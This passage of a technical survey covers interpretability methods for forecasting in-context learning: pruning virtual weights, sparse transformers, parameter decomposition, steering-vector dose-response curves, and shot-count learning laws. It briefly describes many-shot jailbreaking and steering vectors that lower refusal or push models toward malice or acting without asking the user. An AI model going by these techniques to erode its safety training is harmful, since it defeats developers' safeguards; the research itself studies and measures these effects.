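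A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to whether it helps. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters, and these were helpful. But a feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights on Arabic script, where they were ineffective and harmful.

In a third case, large weights nearly cancel. One feature responds to newlines in code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. The same positions also affect the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two effects add up to a roughly constant amount. The most helpful weights include negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which keep the feature off when the current token isn't a newline.

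Attention weights depend even more on context. Suppose a head attends equally to two earlier labels, and a virtual weight raises one label's attention score by 1, which shifts the split from 50–50 to 73–27. If both labels are "foo", the head's output doesn't change. If one is "foo" and the other "bar", and full attention to "foo" would add 2 to the margin while full attention to "bar" would subtract 2, the same weight changes the margin by 0.92. So the size of a connection does not determine its effect on an answer, even when the connection is active.

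Nevertheless, the most effective weights in the model were overwhelmingly helpful. Turner's team sampled 1,111 weights, and in each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, and the least effective ones had almost no effect on the loss.

### Pruning the virtual weights

If most virtual weights are noise, removing them might leave a small model that a person can read. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text.

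| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
| --- | --- |
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing weights in order of size was much worse at every level. But even with 85% gone, about 50 million weights remain, 17 times the number of parameters in the original transformer. Removing 99%, which leaves roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, hurt performance badly.

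Measuring helpfulness directly doesn't suggest a much smaller model. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, which would be about 158 million in the whole model. Many of these effects are tiny, and some can't be distinguished from zero. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the weights, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%. These estimates add up the effects of ablating weights one at a time, which may not match the effect of removing many together.

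In the same sample, the harmful effects added up to only about a thirteenth of the helpful ones, so interference does this model little harm on average over the training text. This helps forecasting slightly, since a researcher could drop the least effective weights and still predict the average loss well.

Effectiveness is an average over the training text, so it doesn't necessarily let the researcher predict behavior on a few-shot prompt. A weight that changes the predictions by 0.1 nats on only one token in a billion has an average effectiveness of 10⁻¹⁰. This is slightly below the cutoff for removing 70% of the weights, so pruning would delete the weight even if a particular few-shot task depended on it.

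The experiment also covers only a very small model. In a model with more layers, features affect one another through many intermediate steps, and in a model with normalization, the denominator changes with the prompt, so virtual weights no longer have a fixed effect. The number of feature pairs also grows with the square of the number of features, so the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, has about 900 trillion pairs. Turner and colleagues write that neither of their measures scales well to frontier models. They doubt that a better way of scoring weights would help much, and expect more from a better choice of features, which would make most connections unnecessary.

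### Training a model with sparse weights

Another approach is to train a model that has few connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few residual stream channels, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many channels.

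The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons, attention channels, and reads or writes to the residual stream) that kept the loss below a target while every other node was fixed at its average value. At a given task loss, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from an ordinary model with the same loss on general text. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotes, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head then copies the type of quote to the end.

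The team used a second circuit to predict the model's behavior on new prompts. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares this average with a threshold. The average shrinks as the list gets longer. If two brackets each contribute 1, the average is 0.2 over 10 tokens and 0.05 over 40. The team therefore expected the model to treat a long nested list as flat, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused the model to close a flat list with two brackets, as the circuit implied.

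These correct predictions about how behavior changes as the prompt grows were derived from a mechanism, and forecasting in-context learning requires predictions of the same type. The mechanism supplied the direction of the change and the rule that the signal falls in proportion to length. To forecast the length at which the answer flips, a researcher would also need the threshold, the strength of the signal and everything else that affects the two logits. That might be feasible in a circuit this small.

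The drawback of sparse models, Gao and colleagues report, is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. With the total number of parameters fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better, but the team found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They don't expect sparse models to match frontier models, and suggest building them up to about the level of GPT-3.

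They also tried to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one by training the sparse model together with "bridges", maps that translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type signal and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. The ordinary model had only four layers, and the team calls these results preliminary.

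### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit that performs a task may still work differently from the model it came from. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and repeated the search for small circuits. The sparse models again mostly had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then tested whether the circuits matched the models.

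The most worrying test used a nonsense task. In the normal task, the model completes "when rita went to the woods," with "she" and the same sentence about Leo with "he". In the nonsense task, the right answers are "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. The model had never learned this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% right. The normal task needed about 10 nodes. So the search can assemble a circuit for a behavior that the full model doesn't have.

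Circuits for real tasks had similar problems. In one, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, but in the full model it focused on the name. In others, nodes tracked the gender of the first name or recognized questions, but the same nodes did not do so in the full model.

Drori searched for circuits using sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", where the next word should be a pronoun matching the first person's gender. The two people in these sentences always had different genders, so a circuit could either match the first name or choose the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender, and the full model scored 81% on such sentences. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 found only the second rule, which gives the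 right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences. A forecast based on one of these circuits would put the full model's accuracy on those sentences about 80 points too low.

Drori's search replaced removed nodes with zeros, while the OpenAI team used averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori concedes that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The final normalization probably played a part too, by amplifying the few contributions that remained. Holding its denominator at the original value led to larger circuits. It improved the results on same-gender sentences in one model but made them worse in another.

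Drori attributes these failures to the search and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The bracket circuit is better supported than the circuits in Drori's tests because its predictions held in the full model. But the OpenAI team's main result, circuits one sixteenth the size, comes from comparing circuits found by the kind of search Drori criticizes, so it might change with a stricter test of faithfulness.

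### Splitting the weights of a trained model

In a reply to Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition points out that a search for a small circuit, when it removes many nodes at once, can discard nodes that matter but whose effects cancel. Suppose components A and B add +3 and −3 to a logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so the search would discard both, although removing either one alone would move the logit by 3. The researcher recommends removing random subsets of the discarded nodes, or the subsets whose removal does the most damage.

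Parameter decomposition applies this idea to the model's weights. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), introduced in 2025, writes all the weights of a network as a sum of simpler pieces, chosen so that as few as possible are necessary on any input. It recovered known mechanisms in toy models. But each piece is as large as the whole network, so the method takes too much compute to use on language models. A successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, uses smaller pieces and tests them by random ablation.

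Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model with a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Most of the work took place at Goodfire, an interpretability company. VPD writes each weight matrix W as

```
W = u1 v1ᵀ + u2 v2ᵀ + ... + remainder
```

Each term, called a subcomponent, reads one direction (v) and writes one direction (u). For every token, a separate trained network gives each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1. Training keeps the number of important subcomponents low. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the unimportant ones are partly or fully removed in any combination, including combinations optimized to change the output as much as possible. In the example with +3 and −3, both A and B would count as important.

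The team decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use overall, and 205 were needed for an average token. The table shows how well the model works when the team keeps different sets of subcomponents and removes the rest. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

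| What remains of the weights | Loss (nats per token) | Equivalent share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with random parts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| All with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| All with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Decomposing the model does not reduce its capability, because the subcomponents and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights. But if a researcher tries to explain the output by keeping only the subcomponents with importance above zero, the loss rises by 0.23 nats. The probability of the true next token then falls by about a fifth (as a geometric average), which is a large error for a numerical forecast.

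The guarantee about removing unimportant subcomponents is also limited. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 when the optimizer had 20 steps to find a damaging combination, 3.8 with 80 steps and 25 with 160. Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such combinations wouldn't be desirable, but don't claim to know exactly how much resistance a faithful decomposition should have.

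VPD has two advantages for studying in-context learning. Most of its query and key subcomponents span several attention heads, so it can describe a computation that no single head performs. It also splits attention scores into interactions between query and key subcomponents, whereas attribution graphs take the attention pattern as given. VPD also seems less sensitive to dictionary size. Given up to four times as many subcomponents, it used about the same number, while transcoders kept splitting their features into narrower ones. VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same rise in loss, but this advantage disappeared when both were trained on matching objectives.

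Turner and colleagues point out that virtual weights between subcomponents would also have interference, since subcomponents communicate through a crowded residual stream too. Braun's team found that the weights alone were not enough to describe attention interactions and had to add the typical sign of each subcomponent's activation, which comes from the data. The importance values are specific to each token of each input, so they show which parts of the weights matter on a prompt someone has already run.

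### Transcoders with few connections

A third proposal leaves the original model unchanged and limits the connections in its replacement. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Drori describes a transcoder with a mask that multiplies each virtual weight by 1 or 0. Training adds a penalty for connections that stay on, so each feature depends on only a few earlier features. The replacement model computes the feature's activation from those alone, without an error term.

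This removes the need to choose a cutoff after training, because two features are either connected or not. The connections are also the same on every prompt, which Drori presents as an answer to the interference weights that Anthropic encountered. If the sparse version predicted the original model's output well, a researcher could calculate how a change in one feature would spread to others on a new prompt.

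The evidence is still limited, though Drori calls the early results "moderately encouraging". The reconstruction error falls as the transcoder uses more connections, and many features and connections look interpretable, but practical and conceptual problems remain. The original model loses no capability, but the replacement has extra error. The mask also needs one entry for every virtual weight, which would mean 100 trillion entries for a single pair of layers with 10 million features each.

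Fewer connections don't guarantee the right ones either. If a one-step shortcut needs fewer connections than the real computation, a penalty on connections might encourage the shortcut. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found such shortcuts in ordinary cross-layer transcoders.

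## Steering experiments and their dose-response curves

In a steering experiment, the researcher adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs, varies the vector's strength, and measures the behavior at each strength. This is the most direct test of how activation strength affects output, whereas the methods discussed so far try to infer behavior from a model's parts. The resulting dose-response curve is closer to a forecast than a list of components is, but researchers can seldom predict its shape before measuring it.

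### Building and adding the vector

Most of the studies here build the vector as a difference of means:

1. Collect one set of texts that show a trait and another set that show its opposite or simply lack it.
2. Run the model on every text and record the residual stream at one layer, often at the last token.
3. Average the recordings within each set and subtract one average from the other.
4. On a new prompt, add the resulting vector to the stream at the same layer, multiplied by a number α.

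```
v = average over positive texts - average over negative texts
steered stream = stream + α × v
```

The number α is the dose, and a negative dose pushes away from the trait. Suppose the positive texts give activations of (3, 1) and (5, 1), and the negative ones give (0, 1) and (2, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so their difference, v, is (3, −1). A dose of 0.5 moves an activation of (2, 2) to (3.5, 1.5). Unlike a function vector, which is built from the outputs of selected heads, v is computed from the whole residual stream, so it does not identify which components produced the difference.

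### Slopes, and prompts that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models on 40 sets of two-option questions, most of them about personality and opinions. At seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5, they measured the margin, which is the logit of the option that shows the trait minus the logit of the other. They fitted a straight line to the dose-response curve, which plots the margin against the dose, and called the line's slope steerability.

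If the average margin is −0.5, 1.0 and 2.5 at doses of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 1.5. But the average slope would also be 1.5 if half the prompts had a slope of 4 and the other half a slope of −1. On the second half, steering toward the trait makes the model less likely to show it. Tan and colleagues call such prompts anti-steerable, and in many of their datasets they made up almost half of the prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that 29% to 43% of samples moved the wrong way, depending on the wording of the training prompts, although the average effect was positive with every wording.

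Part of the variation comes from irrelevant details, such as whether the trait-showing option is labeled A or B. Tan's team gave that option each label equally often, yet steering still worked better toward A in some datasets and toward B in others. In several datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) therefore tries to predict, before the model finishes its answer, whether a steering attempt will succeed.

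### The shape that theory predicts

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive dose-response curves for a simplified model that has learned the next-token probabilities of its training data exactly. For each token z, let M(z) be the average log-probability of z after the positive texts minus its average after the negative ones. With p(z) as the unsteered probability, their definitions imply:

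```
steered probability of z = p(z) × exp(α × M(z)) / (sum of the same product over all tokens)
```

The table applies this to three tokens. X is unrelated to the concept and has M = 0, while Y and Z belong to it and have M = 1 and M = 2.

| Dose | X | Y | Z | Y and Z together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
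| 3 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

As the steering dose increases, the probability of token Y rises and then falls when token Z overtakes it, and most tokens behave this way. The probability of the whole concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that in this model a small dose in either direction raises the loss in proportion to the square of the dose. For a real transformer, they prove that at very large doses normalization makes the output depend only on the steering vector and not on the prompt.

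Their experiments on 11 language models and 12 concepts mostly matched these shapes. The exceptions included doses at which punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. But the theory doesn't give numerical values for a real model. The dose at which a token's probability peaks differs from prompt to prompt, and when they steered at intermediate layers, the tokens that dominated at large doses were generally not the ones with extreme values of M.

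### Where a straight line is enough

The dose-response curve can be nearly linear over a narrow range of doses. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered 14 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters toward five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and scored their answers to a moral questionnaire. The largest dose was 20% of the typical length of the residual stream. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, a line with a positive slope explained at least 90% of the variance in the score.

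This evidence is weaker than it looks because, for each combination, Yu and colleagues picked the layer with the steepest slope among those that already met the 90% condition. Nearly every combination therefore has some layer with a straight-line response, but a layer chosen in advance might not have one. Each line is also based on only seven doses, and most smooth curves look straight over a short enough range.

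The slopes varied a great deal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the slope for care was almost six times the slope for authority. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, raised the slope from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B, but cut it by a factor of two to four in the Qwen models. Predicting the tuned Mistral model's slope from the raw model's would have given a value twenty times too small.

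### Predicting which vectors will work

A researcher might still be able to predict a vector's effect from something easier to measure than the dose-response curve. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses output alignment. At each layer, Billa applies the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix to the residual stream and records how often the right answer ranks first. Billa then steers prompts toward a chosen answer and measures how much its probability rises.

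Across 24 question families in five models, the highest alignment at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest rise in probability from steering. Questions about continents had an alignment of about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the chosen answer by 0.77 in Llama-8B. Odd-or-even questions had an alignment below 0.05, and steering typically raised the probability by less than 0.01. Alignment in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted the ranking in Llama-8B almost as well as Llama-8B's own alignment did, so a small model could screen concepts for a larger one.

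Billa explains the link through the steering vector's direct effect on the answer token's logit. This explanation fits the setup, in which every answer is a single token and the vector is the difference between prompts with that answer and prompts with others. It doesn't apply to function vectors, which work best many layers before the answer becomes readable. In Billa's test with refusal, which is a behavior rather than a fact, steering worked at the middle layer.

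The families were also carefully matched, with two answer classes each, about 22 items per class and consistent wording. When Billa compared five unmatched kinds of task, such as arithmetic and analogies, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. A rank correlation only orders the concepts, so predicting the size of the rise for a new concept would also require a fitted curve.

Other predictors use the training activations. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divide the squared distance between the two averages by the spread within the two sets:

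```
separation = |v|² / (total variance of positive set + total variance of negative set)
```

If the averages of the two sets are 4 apart and each set has a total variance of 8, the separation is 4²/(8 + 8) = 1. Doubling the variances halves it. Across six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets, separation had a correlation of 0.76 with the slope on held-out questions, and controlling for the layer or the dataset hardly changed the correlation. This leaves about 42% of the variance in slopes unexplained (1 − 0.76²). In artificial data with a known true direction, separation mainly tracked how closely the vector matched that direction.

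Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of public figures. They found no relationship between the separation of the positive and negative examples and the quality of steering. The correlation was −0.045, and separation explained 0.2% of the variance in quality.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Bas and Novak seem not to have divided by the spread, although their paper describes the measure once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores. Their outcome was the average trait score that a judge model gave to free-form answers. That score can be high because the model already shows the trait, whereas a slope measures only the change. The trait score also peaked at low to moderate doses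 and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. So a predictor that works for the initial slope in a choice between two options may be of little use for predicting the quality of a whole answer at a strong dose.

### Why the same method gives different results

Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, offers an explanation for the uneven results. Across 36 behavior datasets, steering was more reliable when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. When these directions vary widely, the average difference is a poor approximation of the individual differences. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for many behaviors.

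Curvature could have the same effect. Suppose a model represents a trait as a position on a circle of radius 1. A push of length 1 along the tangent turns the activation by 45 degrees and puts it 1.4 from the center. A push of length 3 turns it by only 72 degrees and puts it 3.2 from the center, far from any activation the model normally produces. Longer pushes therefore add little to the response but do more damage. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Curveball Steering* that, for four traits, distances within the activation data often differ substantially from straight-line distances, by amounts that depend on the trait. Steering along curved paths worked better than straight-line steering in two small models.

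Crowding among features may also contribute. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested whether a sparse autoencoder feature's overlap with its nearest neighbor is related to how easily the feature steers the model. The correlations were modest, with magnitudes of about 0.2 to 0.4 in two of its settings.

### Curves that change with the trait and the setting

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model acting as an agent with tools for running code, searching the web and asking the user for help. The steering vectors came from probes, which are linear functions trained to tell apart prompts that encourage a trait and prompts that discourage it. In the table, probe R² measures how well the probe separates the two kinds of prompt. The last column gives the increase in tool calls, excluding questions to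 the user, at the best setting for each trait, in standard deviations.

| Trait | Probe R² | Shape of the curve | Increase in tool calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 0.865 | Rises, then collapses | 1.04 |
| Deference | 0.737 | Rises, then collapses | 0.80 |
| Eagerness to use tools | 0.792 | Worsens, then jumps to a new behavior | 0.39 |
| Persistence | 0.561 | Only suppresses activity | 0.28 |
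| Risk calibration | 0.795 | Only suppresses activity | 0.00 |

Neither probe accuracy nor vector length predicted the shape of the dose-response curve. The probes for tool use and risk calibration read the same layer and were almost equally accurate, yet one vector changed what the model did and the other only made it do less. For tool use, a dose of 2 raised the share of scenarios with no tool calls from 38% to 58%, but a dose of 3 produced more than three times the usual number of calls, mostly web searches. A line fitted to the lower doses would have predicted fewer calls at dose 3. Yap tested only a few doses per trait, so the shapes are approximate.

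The effect of a steering vector also depends on the setting. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared the effect of refusal vectors in ordinary chat with their effect when the same model worked as an agent. The table shows how the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect varied with dose, along with the dose at the midpoint of each fitted curve.

| Model and direction | Midpoint dose in chat | Midpoint dose as agent | Range of the ratio |
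| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.91 to 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| OLMo-2-7B, less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.59 to 3.88 |

In every row, the agent setting strengthens the effect at one dose and weakens it at another. Pinto recommends comparing midpoints instead, which requires measuring the whole curve in both settings. Pinto also registered a method for predicting the midpoint shift in advance, but it failed on new data.

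Most of these results suggest that a researcher can often fit a curve to a few doses of one vector, on one model and one task, and use it to predict the effects of doses in between. The fitted slope or midpoint doesn't transfer reliably to another trait, a tuned version of the same model or another setting, and the curve may bend, collapse or reverse beyond the tested range.

### Persona vectors and reading the prompt

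A vector can also be used for measurement. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) computes vectors for traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make up facts. Each vector is the difference between the mean activations under instructions that encourage the trait and those under instructions that discourage it. The paper then projects the activation at the last token of a new prompt onto the vector, which gives a single number for how far the activation lies in that direction. This number is computed before the model writes anything, so it is a forecast in the sense used here.

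The correlation between the projection and the trait score of the answers that followed was 0.75 to 0.83, so the projection accounts for 56% to 69% of the variance. If trait scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, a correlation of 0.8 leaves a typical error of 18 points. Most of the correlation came from the contrast between instructions that encourage the trait and those that discourage it. It was weaker among prompts of the same type, where a person couldn't guess the result from reading the prompt.

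Turning the projection into a trait score also requires a line fitted to earlier measurements on the same model. This is a reasonable way to forecast, and it does not require a circuit.

### What a curve leaves open about the circuit

A dose-response curve shows how much later layers respond to a change along a given direction. It measures the total effect, including anything the later layers do to counteract the change. With random vectors of the same length as a control, the curve is good evidence that the direction can influence the behavior.

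A dose-response curve doesn't show that the model uses the steered direction without steering, or which heads and neurons would write to it. Two models with different circuits upstream of the steered layer could have the same curve. The direction isn't unique either, since Braun trained vectors on seven kinds of prompt for the same behaviors and got clearly different directions that worked about equally well. A vector's label can also be misleading. All five of Yap's vectors mainly moved the model along one scale, from asking the user to acting alone.

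Forecasting in-context learning from a dose-response curve also requires relating the number of shots to the steering dose. A researcher who knows the accuracy at every dose still needs to know how far 16 examples move the activations along the vector, and whether the examples change anything else that matters. The next section describes a joint model of steering and shots that estimates their combined effect from behavior.

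## Fitting learning curves without looking inside the model

Researchers can also forecast in-context learning without knowing which heads or features produce it. They measure a model's behavior at several shot counts, fit an equation to the measurements, and use it to calculate the behavior at other shot counts. This is the main alternative to forecasting from circuits, and it already yields numerical forecasts of behavior, including the number of shots at which a model's answer flips.

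### Power laws and a Bayesian alternative

In 2024, researchers studied many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of examples, or shots, leads a model to do what its developers trained it not to do. They reported that the loss on the target answer falls roughly as a power of the number of shots. For example, if the loss is 4 nats after one shot and the exponent is −0.5, the loss is 2 nats after 4 shots and 1 nat after 16. The answer's probability then rises from 2% to 14% and then to 37%.

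Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a different curve from Bayes' theorem. They treat the model as an ideal learner that is unsure which task the examples come from. With two candidate tasks, their formula amounts to this:

```
probability of the next example = share1 × P1 + share2 × P2
share1 / share2 = (prior1 / prior2) × (P1 / P2)^(K × N)
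```

P1 is the probability of an example under the task that the prompt demonstrates, and P2 is its probability under the other task. The two shares sum to one, and K sets how much each example counts. Suppose the prior is 0.1 for the demonstrated task and 0.9 for the other, P1 is 0.8, P2 is 0.4 and K is 1. Each example then doubles the odds in favor of the demonstrated task, from 1:9 to 32:9 after five examples. The probability of the next example rises from 0.44 to 0.71 over those five examples and approaches 0.8 with more.

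Arora's team compared this law with three others on small GPT-2-style models, which they trained on synthetic text from five random processes. The errors in the table are percentages of the average probability.

| Law | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error on the rest of the curve when fitted to its first 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% |
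| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% |

The four laws fit the data almost equally well, but their errors differ by a factor of more than two in extrapolation, and the Bayesian law's advantage appears only there. A close fit is therefore weak evidence for any particular law.

Arora and colleagues also checked whether the fitted parameters measure what their names suggest. The five processes were equally common in training, and the fitted priors were roughly equal, though noisy. K generally rose with the length of each example, because longer examples are more informative. They found that instruction tuning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's prior of harmful behavior but not the rate at which examples bring it back.

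### Deriving the belief-dynamics equation

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) combine in-context examples (shots) and activation steering in one equation. They asked chat models whether they would say a given statement, after showing them similar questions answered as a persona such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist would answer them. They define "belief" as the probability that the model gives the persona's answer. The steering dose is m, and α is an exponent that slows the accumulation of evidence.

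1. Let c be the persona and c' everything else. By Bayes' theorem, the log odds of c after reading the prompt equal the log odds before it plus the log of a ratio, which is the probability of the prompt under c divided by its probability under c'.
2. Every answer in the prompt fits the persona. If each one counts equally against c', the log of the ratio grows in proportion to the number of shots, N.
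3. Real models learn less from later examples. Suppose the loss on the nth example, above its floor, is A/n^α. The sum over N examples is approximately A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α), which Bigelow's team writes as γN^(1−α). With α at 0.5, four times as many examples supply twice the evidence.
4. Suppose the concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the log odds rise in proportion to how far an activation lies along it. Adding m times that direction then adds a fixed amount, a × m, whatever the prompt contains.
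5. The log odds with no examples and no steering are a constant, b. Adding the three parts gives the equation.

```
log odds    = a × m + b + γ × N^(1-α)
probability = 1 / (1 + exp(-log odds))
```

One equation in the paper has minus signs inside the logistic function. Under the function's standard definition, those signs would make the persona's answer less likely with every example, which contradicts the paper's final equation and its data.

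The answer flips when the log odds are zero and the probability is 50%. Solving for the number of shots gives the crossover point:

```
N* = [ -(a × m + b) / γ ]^(1/(1-α))
```

In an invented case with b = −4, γ = 0.8, α = 0.5 and a = 1, N* is (4/0.8)² = 25 shots without steering and (3/0.8)² ≈ 14 shots with a steering dose of 1.

| Shots | Probability at dose 0 | Probability at dose 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
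| 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The dose adds 1 to the log odds in every row, but it raises the probability by 3 percentage points at 0 shots, 24 at 16 and 5 at 64. Near the crossover, a small change in the dose or the number of shots changes the behavior a great deal. If a × m + b is above zero, the persona's answer is already more likely without examples, so there is no crossover to calculate.

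### How well the equation predicted behavior

For each of five personas, Bigelow and colleagues measured the probability of the persona's answer, averaged over 100 random prompts, at every combination of 25 shot counts from 0 to 128 and 29 steering doses. They fitted the parameters a, b, γ and α to the averages at most of the doses and predicted the averages at the rest, usually leaving out three neighboring doses at a time.

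In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation between predicted and measured values, averaged over the five personas, was 0.98 for probabilities at the held-out doses and 0.97 for crossover points. The two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. The correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which took on the personas after only a few examples. Personality traits that the model already shows without examples were harder to predict, with a correlation of 0.87.

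The team also tried a task closer to labeling from examples, in which the prompt labeled financial news "positive", "neutral" or "negative" but with the labels' meanings swapped. The correlation was 0.96, although the model needed many more shots than for the personas. This is the best evidence that the equation applies beyond personas.

These results are impressive, but the test was easy. The team fitted four parameters separately for each combination of model and task, using data from every number of shots in that task. Most held-out doses had fitted doses on both sides, in steps as small as 0.1. The test therefore shows that the equation can fill gaps in a grid of measurements, but not that parameters fitted on one persona work for another or that a curve measured up to 8 shots predicts the result at 64.

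Extrapolating to more shots would be much harder. In the invented case, suppose the true values are γ = 0.9 and α = 0.6 instead of 0.8 and 0.5. The two curves differ by less than 2.5 percentage points of probability at every number of shots up to 8, a gap that measurement noise could hide. But the curve with the original values flips at 25 shots, and the other flips at 42.

A high correlation also doesn't rule out errors of scale, such as predictions that are all half the true value. Long stretches of the probability curve are close to 100%, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Bigelow's team gave these stretches less weight when fitting.

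The equation describes averages, and the team reports that it fits them better than it fits the raw data. An average probability, like an average margin, doesn't determine how the model will answer a particular prompt.

The range of conditions was limited too. Bigelow's team chose personas that the models rarely adopt at first and adopt almost completely within 128 shots, so the data contain whole S-shaped curves. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. In the others it worked well at only one or a few layers, which the team had to find by trying many. At very large steering strengths, the probability of the persona's answer went back to about 50% even with many examples.

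The equation also assumes that a concept and its opposite are the only two possibilities. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering a model toward sadness also changed its belief about anger. A forecast of several related behaviors would need terms for such side effects between pairs of concepts, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of concepts.

### Does steering act like prior evidence?

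In the belief-dynamics equation, steering shifts the log odds by a constant amount, so a dose that adds 1 before any examples should still add 1 after 16. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*.

Two predictions can be the same but differ in how much new evidence would change them. Someone with no initial opinion about a coin predicts a 50% chance of heads after seeing one head in two tosses, and also after 20 heads in 40. One more head moves the first prediction to 60% but the second to only 51%. To measure this resistance to change in language models, Li's team brought models to similar predictions in different ways and then showed them all the same new tosses.

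A steering vector could give a model the same prediction as a written record of tosses. But in the two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses erased the vector's effect, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. In a third model, which partly replaces attention with another mechanism, the effect persisted. The erasure doesn't fit a constant head start, but it doesn't refute the equation for personas, because the task was different and the team added some vectors only once, at the end of the record.

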